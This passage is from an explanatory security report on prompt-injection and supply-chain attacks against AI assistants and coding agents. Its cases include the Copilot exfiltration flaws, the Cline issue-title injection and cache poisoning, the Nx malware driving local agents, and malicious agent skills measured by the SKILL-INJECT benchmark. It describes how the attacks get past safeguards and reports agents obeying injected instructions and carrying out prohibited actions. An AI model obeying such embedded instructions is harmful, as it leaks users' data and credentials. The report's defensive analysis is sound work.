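This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. A public help bot with access only to published manuals has no private data to leak. An assistant limited to documents written inside the company is much safer, although an employee might save a stranger's text among them. An email summariser with no tools can process both private and hostile messages, but if it displays plain text and loads no images, an injection can only distort the summary. Copilot met all three conditions at the time of EchoLeak, even though Microsoft had tried to prevent the third.

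The same conditions apply to Microsoft's competitors. ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that investigates a question over many steps, could connect to a user's Gmail account and browse the web. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with instructions the user could not see made the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and open a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no known campaign against users.

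This test is better at ruling attacks out than at predicting them. An assistant that meets all three conditions may still resist most injections. Failing one condition doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as deleting files, which requires no way to send data out. The third condition is also hard to check. Microsoft's engineers could see that Copilot sent no email and that its page loaded images only from approved sites, but they missed the relay in Teams.

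Ori Lahav of the security company Rubrik applied the same three conditions to Copilot in November 2026. He said that these conditions also make an assistant useful and that all three are expanding, according to *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, HeadTopics' Japanese report of his briefing.

### New ways out in 2026

Researchers kept finding data-theft flaws in Copilot after Microsoft closed EchoLeak. The main ones disclosed in 2026 were these:

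| Attack | Version of Copilot | What the victim did | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt, January | Consumer | Clicked a genuine Microsoft link | Repeated exchanges with the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak, June | Microsoft 365 | Clicked a genuine Microsoft link | An image request relayed by Bing |
| ChatMate, August | Microsoft 365 | Uploaded a document with hidden instructions | An escape from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code |
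| CoSnitch, August | Consumer | Clicked a genuine Microsoft link | Copilot sent it to the attacker's server |
| ReLeak, December | Microsoft 365 | Asked a question that brought in a stranger's email | An image relayed by Bing, a generated document, or code |

The three attacks that start with a link are closer to phishing than EchoLeak was, because the victim has to click. The link contains an instruction, and clicking it submits the instruction to Copilot as though the user had typed it. The link leads to a real Microsoft site, so the attack is harder for a person or a filter to spot. Reprompt told Copilot to do everything twice, because Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). CoSnitch could also reach a victim's connected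 mail and files, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. The researchers who found it learned about Copilot's restrictions by asking Copilot why it had refused their requests.

SearchLeak is the closest of the three to EchoLeak. The security company Varonis, which found it, described it in *SearchLeak* (2026) as one AI-specific weakness combined with two classic web bugs. Copilot had a safeguard that turned its finished answer into plain text so the browser would not load images in it. But the answer appeared on the screen while Copilot was still writing it, as SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains, and the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Bing then relayed the request, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

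Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5. The score would be 7.5 if the victim didn't have to click and the other ratings stayed the same. The advisory also classifies the flaw as command injection, an old category of software weakness that fits the web part of the attack better than the part involving the model.

ReLeak, found by the same team as EchoLeak, brought back the no-click version. The team is now part of Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three separate ways to steal data with an email, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes each. In the first, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing fetched that address. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF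 file containing the address, and Microsoft's own background systems opened it. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, despite restrictions meant to block its network access. The attacks also got past the classifier that had failed to stop EchoLeak.

The image route therefore worked again, through a different relay. Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had dealt with SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, but the ReLeak team reported its flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Either the June repair was too narrow or Bing had another function that could be used the same way. Microsoft finished patching the three ReLeak flaws on 15 November.

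Similar attacks worked on rival products. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak, stole data through ChatGPT's connections to other apps. The attacker supplied a separate web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order, so it never had to write the data into an address.

All of these were researchers' demonstrations. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and Microsoft recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak. The researchers' employers sell security products, so they have a reason to stress how little has improved. Their demonstrations still led Microsoft to issue fixes. Microsoft also paid Rubrik $48,000 for reporting ChatMate, which relied on an ordinary flaw in the software that isolates Copilot's code from the rest of Microsoft's cloud.

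Fixes that web developers already know would remove much of the danger in these cases. Copilot rarely needs to show an image from a stranger's server, so it could block such images with little inconvenience to users, though the block would work only if no approved site relays requests to outside servers. Running code safely is harder, but it's a familiar engineering problem, and Lahav attributed the ChatMate escape to an environment that exposed more than it needed to.

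Copilot can still have private files and strangers' messages in the same context. As long as it does, any new feature that contacts the outside world may give an injection another way to leak data. Reddy and Gujral suggest separating external content from internal material, and report that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. They acknowledge that this makes Copilot less useful. With such a restriction, an employee couldn't ask Copilot to compare a customer's emailed complaint with the company's contract.

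## The Cline compromise: from an issue title to an unauthorised software release

Researchers carried out all the attacks on Copilot as demonstrations. In February 2026, however, an intruder used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the AI coding tool Cline. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. The intruder probably got the token through an attack that began with a prompt injection in an issue title. Reaching the token also required several weaknesses in Cline's build pipeline that were unrelated to language models.

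### An agent for sorting issues

Cline is available as an extension for code editors such as VS Code and as a command-line program that users install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. By Cline's own count, the extension has five million installs. The source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue.

On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an AI agent to give each new issue a first response. Opening an issue started a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks. The job passed the issue's title to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and let the model read and edit files, search the web and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The maintainers also set the agent to respond to anyone, including people with no role in the project.

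### From the title to the publishing token

The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) how a stranger could use an issue title to obtain Cline's publishing tokens. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes the same mechanism.

The job pasted the issue title straight into the model's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before it carried on. Installing a package can run a script bundled with it, so the attacker's code would start as soon as the agent gave the install command, before the model could inspect it. The package seemed to come from Cline because GitHub makes code in anyone's copy of a project reachable under the original project's address, as the security company Snyk explains in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Khan tried the attack on his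 own copy of the project, and Claude ran the code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made.

This gave the attacker control of a job with few privileges. The job could read the source code and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. But GitHub Actions keeps a cache of files so that jobs don't have to download or build them again. Jobs running on a project's main branch share that cache, including jobs that don't need it. In cache poisoning, an attacker who controls a low-privilege job puts tampered files in the cache, and a job with more privileges later loads and runs them.

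The attacker could not overwrite files already in the cache, but GitHub limits each project's cache to 10 GB and makes room by deleting the files that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save tampered ones under the same names. GitHub used to delete files about once a day, but from 20 November 2025 it did so immediately, so an attacker could finish the attack in one job run. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automated it.

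At about 2 a.m. UTC each night, another job built and published a preview version of Cline. It loaded third-party components from the cache, so it would also run the attacker's files, and it held the tokens for publishing to npm and two registries of editor extensions. The job for full releases didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the preview tokens could publish full releases too. The extension registries tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

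| Link in the chain | Needed a language model? | Already public when Khan disclosed the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| The issue title makes the agent run a command | Yes | Yes, Aikido Security had described the same misconfiguration |
| The shared cache carries tampered files to another job | No | Yes, Khan had described it in 2024 |
| The nightly job runs cached files while holding publishing tokens | No | Yes, Khan had warned about release jobs that use the cache |
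| The preview token can publish a full release | No | Yes, it follows from how the registries assign tokens |

GitHub had known about the cache problem for some time. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) says he told GitHub that the credential for writing to the cache stayed valid for six hours, even after the job had ended. GitHub confirmed his findings but replied that they posed no significant security risk, since an attacker had to compromise a job first. GitHub later shortened the period in which the credential could write to the cache, and its code scanner now checks for cache poisoning.

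### The report, the repair and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and made a last attempt on 7 February. The only response was an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its tokens.

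The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension registries. He passed the warning on. On 11 February Cline told him that it had replaced every publishing credential and found no unauthorised releases.

Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked their work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, according to its security advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) reproduces. Cline also revoked the exposed token.

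The figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release within 14 minutes because it came from a user account and not from Cline's automated pipeline. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the preceding month. That is an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so users and automated systems probably installed the unauthorised version as part of their normal routine.

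The intruder left Cline's program identical to the previous release but made the package also install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that can run commands and open files. Likhith treats OpenClaw as a dangerous payload because it can run permanently in the background with access to passwords and keys. Plate points out that the release never started that background service, and says the attack has "more the character of a prank". Plate's reading fits the script better, because the script only installed OpenClaw. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

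The same token could have delivered a program that stole passwords. A release of the editor extension would have been worse, because many of its users receive updates automatically. Rizwan says that Cline successfully replaced the extension tokens on 9 February and that an audit found no unauthorised extension releases. But the anonymous sender claimed on 10 February that the OpenVSX credential still worked, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts.

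### Did the intruder use the agent?

Khan's test shows that an attacker could have entered through the issue agent, but not that this intruder did. In Cline's public job records, Khan had noticed that the nightly release job failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched a trace that Cacheract leaves, so somebody had probably poisoned the cache. Khan wrote in his disclosure that it was unclear whether they had come in through the issue agent, though he called it the most obvious path. After the unauthorised release, he updated the post to say that "presumably" the same flaw had let in whoever published the release.

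Rizwan's post-mortem explains the vulnerability clearly but is vague about how the token was stolen. He describes what an attacker could have done at each step, then moves to 17 February, when a third party used the token. He doesn't report finding a run in which the agent obeyed an attacker, or any record of the token leaving the nightly job.

The most specific evidence comes from Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. He investigated with Raptor, a security tool built on the coding agent Claude Code, and recovered a deleted issue, number 8904, from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions had opened the issue on 28 January. The name imitates GitHub's automation service, with an "l" in place of the first "i". The issue's title contained an injection copied from Khan's tests. Khan's test copy of the project had been public, so the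 intruder could have found the attack there 12 days before Khan disclosed it. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

The issue shows that someone tried to inject Cline's agent three days before the nightly job began to fail. But Bargury could not recover the script that the attacker's package would have downloaded, so there is no public evidence of whether it ran or what it did. His first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), still describes the issue as the confirmed entry point. His working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), do not settle whether version 2.3.0 was released by glthub-actions or by someone else who had obtained the token. He also corrected an early version of his report that had confused Khan's test material with the attacker's.

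Other accounts differ in how much they claim. The Hacker News wrote that the intruder did exactly what Khan had described. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder took the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" exploited the agent. The injection is still the best explanation, since the dates fit and none of these accounts identifies another way in, but it is probable rather than confirmed.

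### A shell for every GitHub user

Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in a build pipeline where it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". If that is literally true, prompt injection contributed little to the incident, because Cline had already let strangers run commands, through a model, on a machine connected to its release process.

The statement is a sound rule for designers, and it matches David C's advice to assume that an attacker gets direct access to the model's tools. It is slightly too strong as a description, because a shell runs any valid command and a model may refuse some. That difference gave Cline little protection. Claude refused nothing in Khan's tests, and even if it had refused most attempts, an attacker could have opened another issue for free. According to Bargury's timeline, glthub-actions opened and closed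 several more test issues over the next three days.

Software projects can also accidentally let strangers run shell commands when no language model is involved. In December 2025, the month Cline added its agent, Khan found a similar flaw in the development tools for Angular, Google's framework for building websites. He describes it in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. A test job copied the name of a contributor's branch (a separate line of changes to the code) into a shell command. An outsider could put a command in the branch name, then make the job run it by proposing a change to the project.

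The Angular job also had few privileges, so Khan used Cacheract to poison the cache. A scheduled job loaded the tampered files and sent him the access token of a bot account. He then worked out how an attacker could go on to take over Angular's main code, but did not try it. Google accepted the argument and paid him $31,337.

The two attacks need almost the same starting access, a GitHub account and the ability to submit a line of text, and they use the same tool and the same cache weakness. An ordinary flaw can therefore give an outsider much the same result with similar effort. Bargury's investigation suggests that the intruder at Cline tried both kinds of attack. A day before opening the Cline issue, glthub-actions had tried to run commands through branch names in a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for security researchers.

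Angular's flaw could not be used against Cline, however. None of the published accounts identifies an ordinary flaw that let outsiders run code in Cline's pipeline during those seven weeks. Without the agent, the shared cache and overpowered tokens would still have existed, but an outsider would have had no known way to reach them. The attack needed these weaknesses as much as it needed the injection. Willison (2026) points out that the agent's job had no access to the important publishing secrets, which would have limited the damage if the job had not shared a cache with the release job.

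### Old techniques and a larger attack surface

Khan and Rizwan both say that the individual techniques were already known, though Rizwan adds that their combination was new. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, compares the case with the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package. In that case, attackers also exploited a job that outsiders could trigger, got into the build pipeline and published malicious versions. Snyk considers the Cline attack new in that its entry point was ordinary language.

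Given this and the Angular case, Rizwan's claim about the combination seems somewhat overstated. Attackers and researchers had already used outsiders' contributions to reach projects' secrets, and Khan had already done so with a poisoned cache. In Cline's case, an agent replaced the faulty script at the start of the attack.

That replacement still enlarged Cline's attack surface. Before 21 December, outsiders could write issue titles, and people read them. Afterwards, an attacker using only familiar techniques could also write a title that triggered a command. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, an entry point that was already open now allowed much more damage for the same effort, and the agent's shell was a new method.

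*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports similar mistakes in workflows from Google and from GitHub itself. GitHub's workflow asked a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. An attacker who could control the wording of the summary could make the shell run part of it. This ordinary script injection would work even if the model had no tools, because the model only had to write the text. Passing the summary to the command as a separate value, as a parameterised query does with a surname, would prevent the shell from running it. Google changed its workflow after the researchers reported the problem.

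*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows that used agents from four AI providers. Each provider's agent was susceptible to at least one serious attack in the setups tested. The worst flaws came from configuration files. When an outsider proposed a change to a project, the agent reviewing it loaded configuration files from the proposal and treated them as instructions from its operator. The attacker could then obtain credentials or distort the agent's verdict. Two of these attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

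A model that ranks instructions perfectly by source would not solve this, because the software around it gives the attacker's file the same authority as the operator's instructions. The developer has to fix that software, for example by loading configuration only from code the maintainers have already accepted. The agent must also read the rest of the proposal to review it, so an injection there could still influence its decision.

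### Repairs that did not change the model

None of Cline's repairs made Claude more resistant to prompt injection. Removing the agent closed the known entry point. Rizwan says that any future automation of this kind will be able to read but not run shell commands. Cline also stopped its release jobs from using the cache. Had it been in place earlier, that change would have protected the publishing tokens from this attack even if the agent had followed instructions from anyone.

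Cline then replaced its permanent npm tokens with trusted publishing, under which the registry accepts a release only from a particular automated job that receives a short-lived credential. Plate and Likhith both found that Cline was already publishing this way before the incident. Plate infers from npm's records that Cline had never turned off the older method, so the old token still worked.

Khan also recommended publishing previews as a separate package, with a token that could not publish the main one. The nightly job would then have held no credentials that an attacker could steal and use against ordinary users. Rizwan's list of completed changes doesn't include this change.

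In June 2026 GitHub closed the route through the cache. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs which outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it. The announcement gives proposed changes and comments on issues as examples but doesn't mention newly opened issues, which appear to fit the rule because any GitHub user can open one. It illustrates the danger with script injection and doesn't mention AI, but the fix works the same way whether the attacker got in through a branch name or by fooling an agent.

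With trusted publishing, an attacker whose code is running inside the release job may still be able to request the temporary credential and publish immediately. Datadog Security Labs lists abuse of trusted publishing among the techniques reported in a series of npm attacks that included compromises of TanStack and UiPath packages. Hive Security, a small blog and a weaker source, attributes the TanStack attack of May 2026 to cache poisoning through a proposed change, with no language model involved. Trusted publishing would have stopped someone from using Cline's token two weeks after the suspicious nightly failures, but the release job also needs protection.

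With these repairs in place, an agent that only reads issues and posts replies adds much less risk. An injection could, for instance, make it recommend a malicious package. A stranger could post the same recommendation, though without the authority of the project's own bot. An agent that fixes the reported bugs is harder to restrict, because it has to run code to test its work. The project can run it in a job with no publishing tokens or shared cache, but the agent's output is new code for the next release, so a maintainer still has to check that an injection hasn't affected it.

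## The Nx compromise and malicious agent skills: supply-chain attacks in code and in text

Six months before the Cline compromise, an attacker stole the publishing token of Nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. That attack also started with a title that a stranger typed on GitHub, but an ordinary shell script ran the title as code, with no language model involved. Comparing the two attacks therefore helps show what prompt injection added at Cline. The comparison is harder for skills, the add-ons that teach AI agents new tasks, because what people install is itself a set of instructions.

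### From a title to the publishing token

On 21 August 2025 Nx's maintainers added an automated job that checked the titles of proposed changes. The job printed each title to its log by pasting it into a shell command, so the shell would run any command an outsider put in the title. About six hours later Adnan Khan, the researcher who went on to find Cline's flaw, pointed this out on X. The maintainers removed the job from the main branch the next afternoon. According to Nx's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, they didn't see how the flaw could expose any secrets, since the job had no access to them.

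The job did hold a temporary GitHub token, however. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, explains how the attacker used it on 24 August:

1. The attacker proposed a change whose title contained shell commands, and the job ran them.
2. The commands took the job's GitHub token, which could write to Nx's project.
3. With that token, the attacker started the release job using an altered script.
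4. The release job held the npm publishing token, and the altered script sent it to the attacker.

The maintainers had already removed the flawed job from the main branch, but it remained in older branches. They believe the attacker aimed the proposal at one of those, and they later reproduced the attack by doing the same. The GitHub token could write to the project because of an old default setting. In February 2023, GitHub made tokens read-only by default for new projects but left existing projects unchanged.

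On the evening of 26 August the attacker published eight malicious versions of the main nx package, along with versions of several related packages. npm removed most of them about four hours later. Nx has roughly six million installs a week.

### What the malicious packages did

Each package contained a script that npm ran during installation. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that, on Linux and macOS, the script collected access tokens, keys and other secrets and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also changed the victim's settings so that opening a terminal would try to shut down the computer. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. An Nx extension for the editor VS Code downloaded the latest version of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

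The script also looked for three command-line AI agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval requests switched off and prompted it to list files that might be sensitive. The script then uploaded those files.

This worked poorly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study of more than a thousand victims, found that the agents helped steal files in fewer than a quarter of cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it can read stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker reworded the request during the attack, and one version, which presented the search as an authorised security test, led to refusals. GitGuardian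 (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the list of files, a similar rate.

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken this way, compared with more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole. The agents therefore added little to the attack. The script was already running with the victim's permissions and could have searched the disk itself, without the risk of a refusal. Wiz suggests that using AI may help malware avoid detection while making it less reliable. GitGuardian calls the refusals a potentially valuable security control, but they don't protect against a script that reads the files directly.

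Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets were leaked publicly. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. GitHub took the repositories down within about eight hours but did not immediately cancel the leaked GitHub tokens, and almost 90% of them were still valid more than a day later.

On 28 August someone began using those tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. Neither company explains the difference. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, 11,168 of them valid, so the second round exposed far more credentials than the first.

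### Nx and Cline side by side

| | Nx, August 2025 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Any GitHub account | Any GitHub account |
| Entry | A shell ran commands in the title of a proposed change | An AI agent probably followed an instruction in an issue title |
| Token theft | The attacker started the release job with an altered script | Tampered cache files probably ran in the nightly release job |
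| Effect | About four hours of releases that stole credentials; more than 1,700 users' secrets leaked | Eight hours of a release that installed OpenClaw; about 4,000 downloads |
| Fix | Trusted publishing, with a person approving each release; maintainers approve outsiders' jobs | No issue agent, no cache in release jobs, trusted publishing |

Each attacker started with only a GitHub account and a line of text, and ended up with a token that could publish to npm. The Nx attacker got in through a badly written script, and the Cline intruder probably did so through prompt injection. Prompt injection is still an extra way in, because fixing the script doesn't close it. Nx could have made its job safe by passing the title to the shell as a separate value, and the maintainers have since turned on a code scanner that catches this type of mistake. But even a project whose scripts are all correct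 becomes vulnerable if it lets an agent with shell access read titles from strangers.

The damage depended little on how the attacker got in. Nx's users suffered much more than Cline's because Nx's attacker published malware that stole credentials, and Cline's intruder could have done the same with Cline's token. Strumpflohner says Nx's "one critical mistake" was that anyone who got into the project's repository could publish to npm. Correcting that mistake limits the harm from both a faulty script and a deceived agent.

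### Installing code and persuading a model

The main obstacle for the author of a malicious package is getting it into the victim's dependency tree, which is all the packages a program installs, including those that its own packages require. Attackers do this by taking over a trusted package or by giving a new one a name that people confuse with a real one. The computer then runs the code without checking whether it is malicious.

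An attacker can inject an instruction without adding anything to the dependency tree, but the model may not follow it. The injected instruction is also limited to what the agent's tools allow, whereas a package usually runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it.

In June 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless the user approved them, according to TecnoAndroid's *indexed-btree*. Attackers responded by moving their code out of install scripts. The package indexed-btree, which imitates a popular library, has no install script, and its malicious code runs when a program calls one of the library's normal functions with a particular value. The package reached about two million downloads a week before the security company Checkmarx identified it, but many npm downloads are automated, so this isn't a count of victims.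 The attack works only if the victim uses the package as well as installing it, but the attacker still doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything.

The compromise of axios in March 2026 shows how large an attack can become without prompt injection. JavaScript programs use axios to send web requests, and it has more than 400 million downloads a month, according to S L and Raj (2026) of the security company Endor Labs. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as a company's founder contacted the lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the maintainer's account of being invited to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message claiming that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control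 of the computer and access to the npm account.

On 31 March the attacker published two malicious versions of axios within 39 minutes. The code of axios itself was unchanged, but the new versions added a dependency that installed malware, so axios users received it automatically. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. npm removed the two versions almost three hours after the first one appeared.

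People and automated systems download axios 400 million times a month, or more than half a million times an hour, though projects set to use an older version would not have received the malware. The attacker had to deceive one person, after which users could install the malicious versions without making any mistake themselves. Earlier that month other attackers had compromised Trivy, LiteLLM, Telnyx and Checkmarx in a campaign that Datadog Security Labs considers unrelated.

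Attackers can also use an injection to get a package installed. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name and treat them as project instructions. This one contained an instruction to install a malicious npm package that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any serious damage and reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The company suspects a website put the file there but could not confirm this.

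Agents may also increase exposure to malicious packages even without prompt injection, because they can install packages that no person chose. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). The estimate comes from a few dozen organisations and may not hold elsewhere.

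### Skills and tool descriptions

A skill is a folder containing a text file that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task, such as making presentations. It may also contain scripts. The agent always sees the skill's name and a short description, and reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Most users get skills from public marketplaces, much as programmers get packages from npm.

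An agent also reads a description of each tool to learn what it does and when to call it. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in that description, such as to read a private file and include its contents in the tool's input. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

An attacker has to get someone to install a malicious skill, as with a package, and the model then has to follow the skill's instructions, as with an injected email. The model is more likely to follow a skill than an email, because it is supposed to follow skills. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that this undermines most defences against prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside material would make skills useless. CaMeL-style designs fix the agent's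 steps from the user's request before the agent reads outside text, but a skill exists to supply steps that the user didn't mention.

### How often agents follow a malicious skill

The *SKILL-INJECT* benchmark measures how often agents obey a harmful instruction inside an otherwise useful skill. It has 23 skills and 202 injection-task pairs. The agents tested were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, running 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

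Thirty of the injections are obviously harmful. One, in a skill for Python programming, is disguised as a data security procedure and makes the agent encrypt the user's files, send the passwords to the attacker and delete the originals. Whether the other 41 are harmful depends on context. For example, one in a presentation skill is an instruction to upload every edited file to a "central server" as a backup, which would be sensible at some companies and theft at others.

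For the obvious injections, the researchers measured how often a single run succeeded. They also put each injection at five different places in the skill file and counted it as a success if any of the five worked:

| Model | Success rate, single run | At least one success in five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
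| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of injections, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much the extra attempts helped. The ranking of models is more informative. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted best, which suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

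With no company policy to guide the agent, context-dependent injections succeeded at rates ranging from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent that backs up a file when a skill tells it to hasn't clearly done anything wrong. The researchers therefore added policies to the agent's instructions, one approving the action and another prohibiting it.

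On average across GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 26.1% of cases and the approved one in only 43.1%. Ideal agents would score 0% and 100%. Making these agents more cautious would block more attacks but also more legitimate work.

The agents carried out the prohibited action more often, in 43.7% of cases, when attackers also controlled the skill's short description, which the agent sees before the user's task. This result probably applies to tool poisoning too, because tool descriptions also reach the model before it starts work, but the benchmark didn't test that.

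Moving the harmful part into a script also made attacks more successful in these tests. Context-dependent attacks succeeded in 53.8% of cases when the instruction was in the text and 71.8% when a script was used, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Someone who can publish a skill can therefore put an attack in either code or prose.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline intruder installed on users' machines, has a public skill marketplace called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security checked 2,857 skills there early in 2026 and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. They looked like useful add-ons, such as a YouTube video summariser, but listed other software as a prerequisite. That software was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs.

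Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account at least a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a later analysis traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings, tricks that would work just as well in a marketplace for ordinary software.

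*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, treats ClawHavoc as the start of a new class of threat because such attacks can work entirely through natural language. The benchmark results show that they can, but most known cases are more ordinary. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they were mainly conventional malware in a new kind of package, and came from a few large campaigns. In ClawHavoc, the skills' text served mostly to get the malware installed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes both setup instructions that told users to run a command and injections that made the agent run one.

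A few skills did things that have no equivalent in an ordinary package. *MalSkillBench* describes one that added itself to the agent's startup routine, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again. Others rewrote the agent's own instructions about its identity and goals.

Figures from later in 2026 suggest that attacks in prose may be more common than ClawHavoc implied. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code when installed or loaded. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Skills can still deliver malware, because a skill can tell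 the agent to run a script later. In November the security company Acronis reported more than 575 OpenClaw skills that delivered trojans, password stealers and cryptocurrency miners, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

### Signing instructions

A digital signature can show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It works the same way on prose as on code, because the check only compares data. npm goes further with provenance, a signed record of which project and automated job built a package. The malicious Nx versions had no provenance, so the maintainers knew the releases had not come from their own pipeline, but npm still let people install them.

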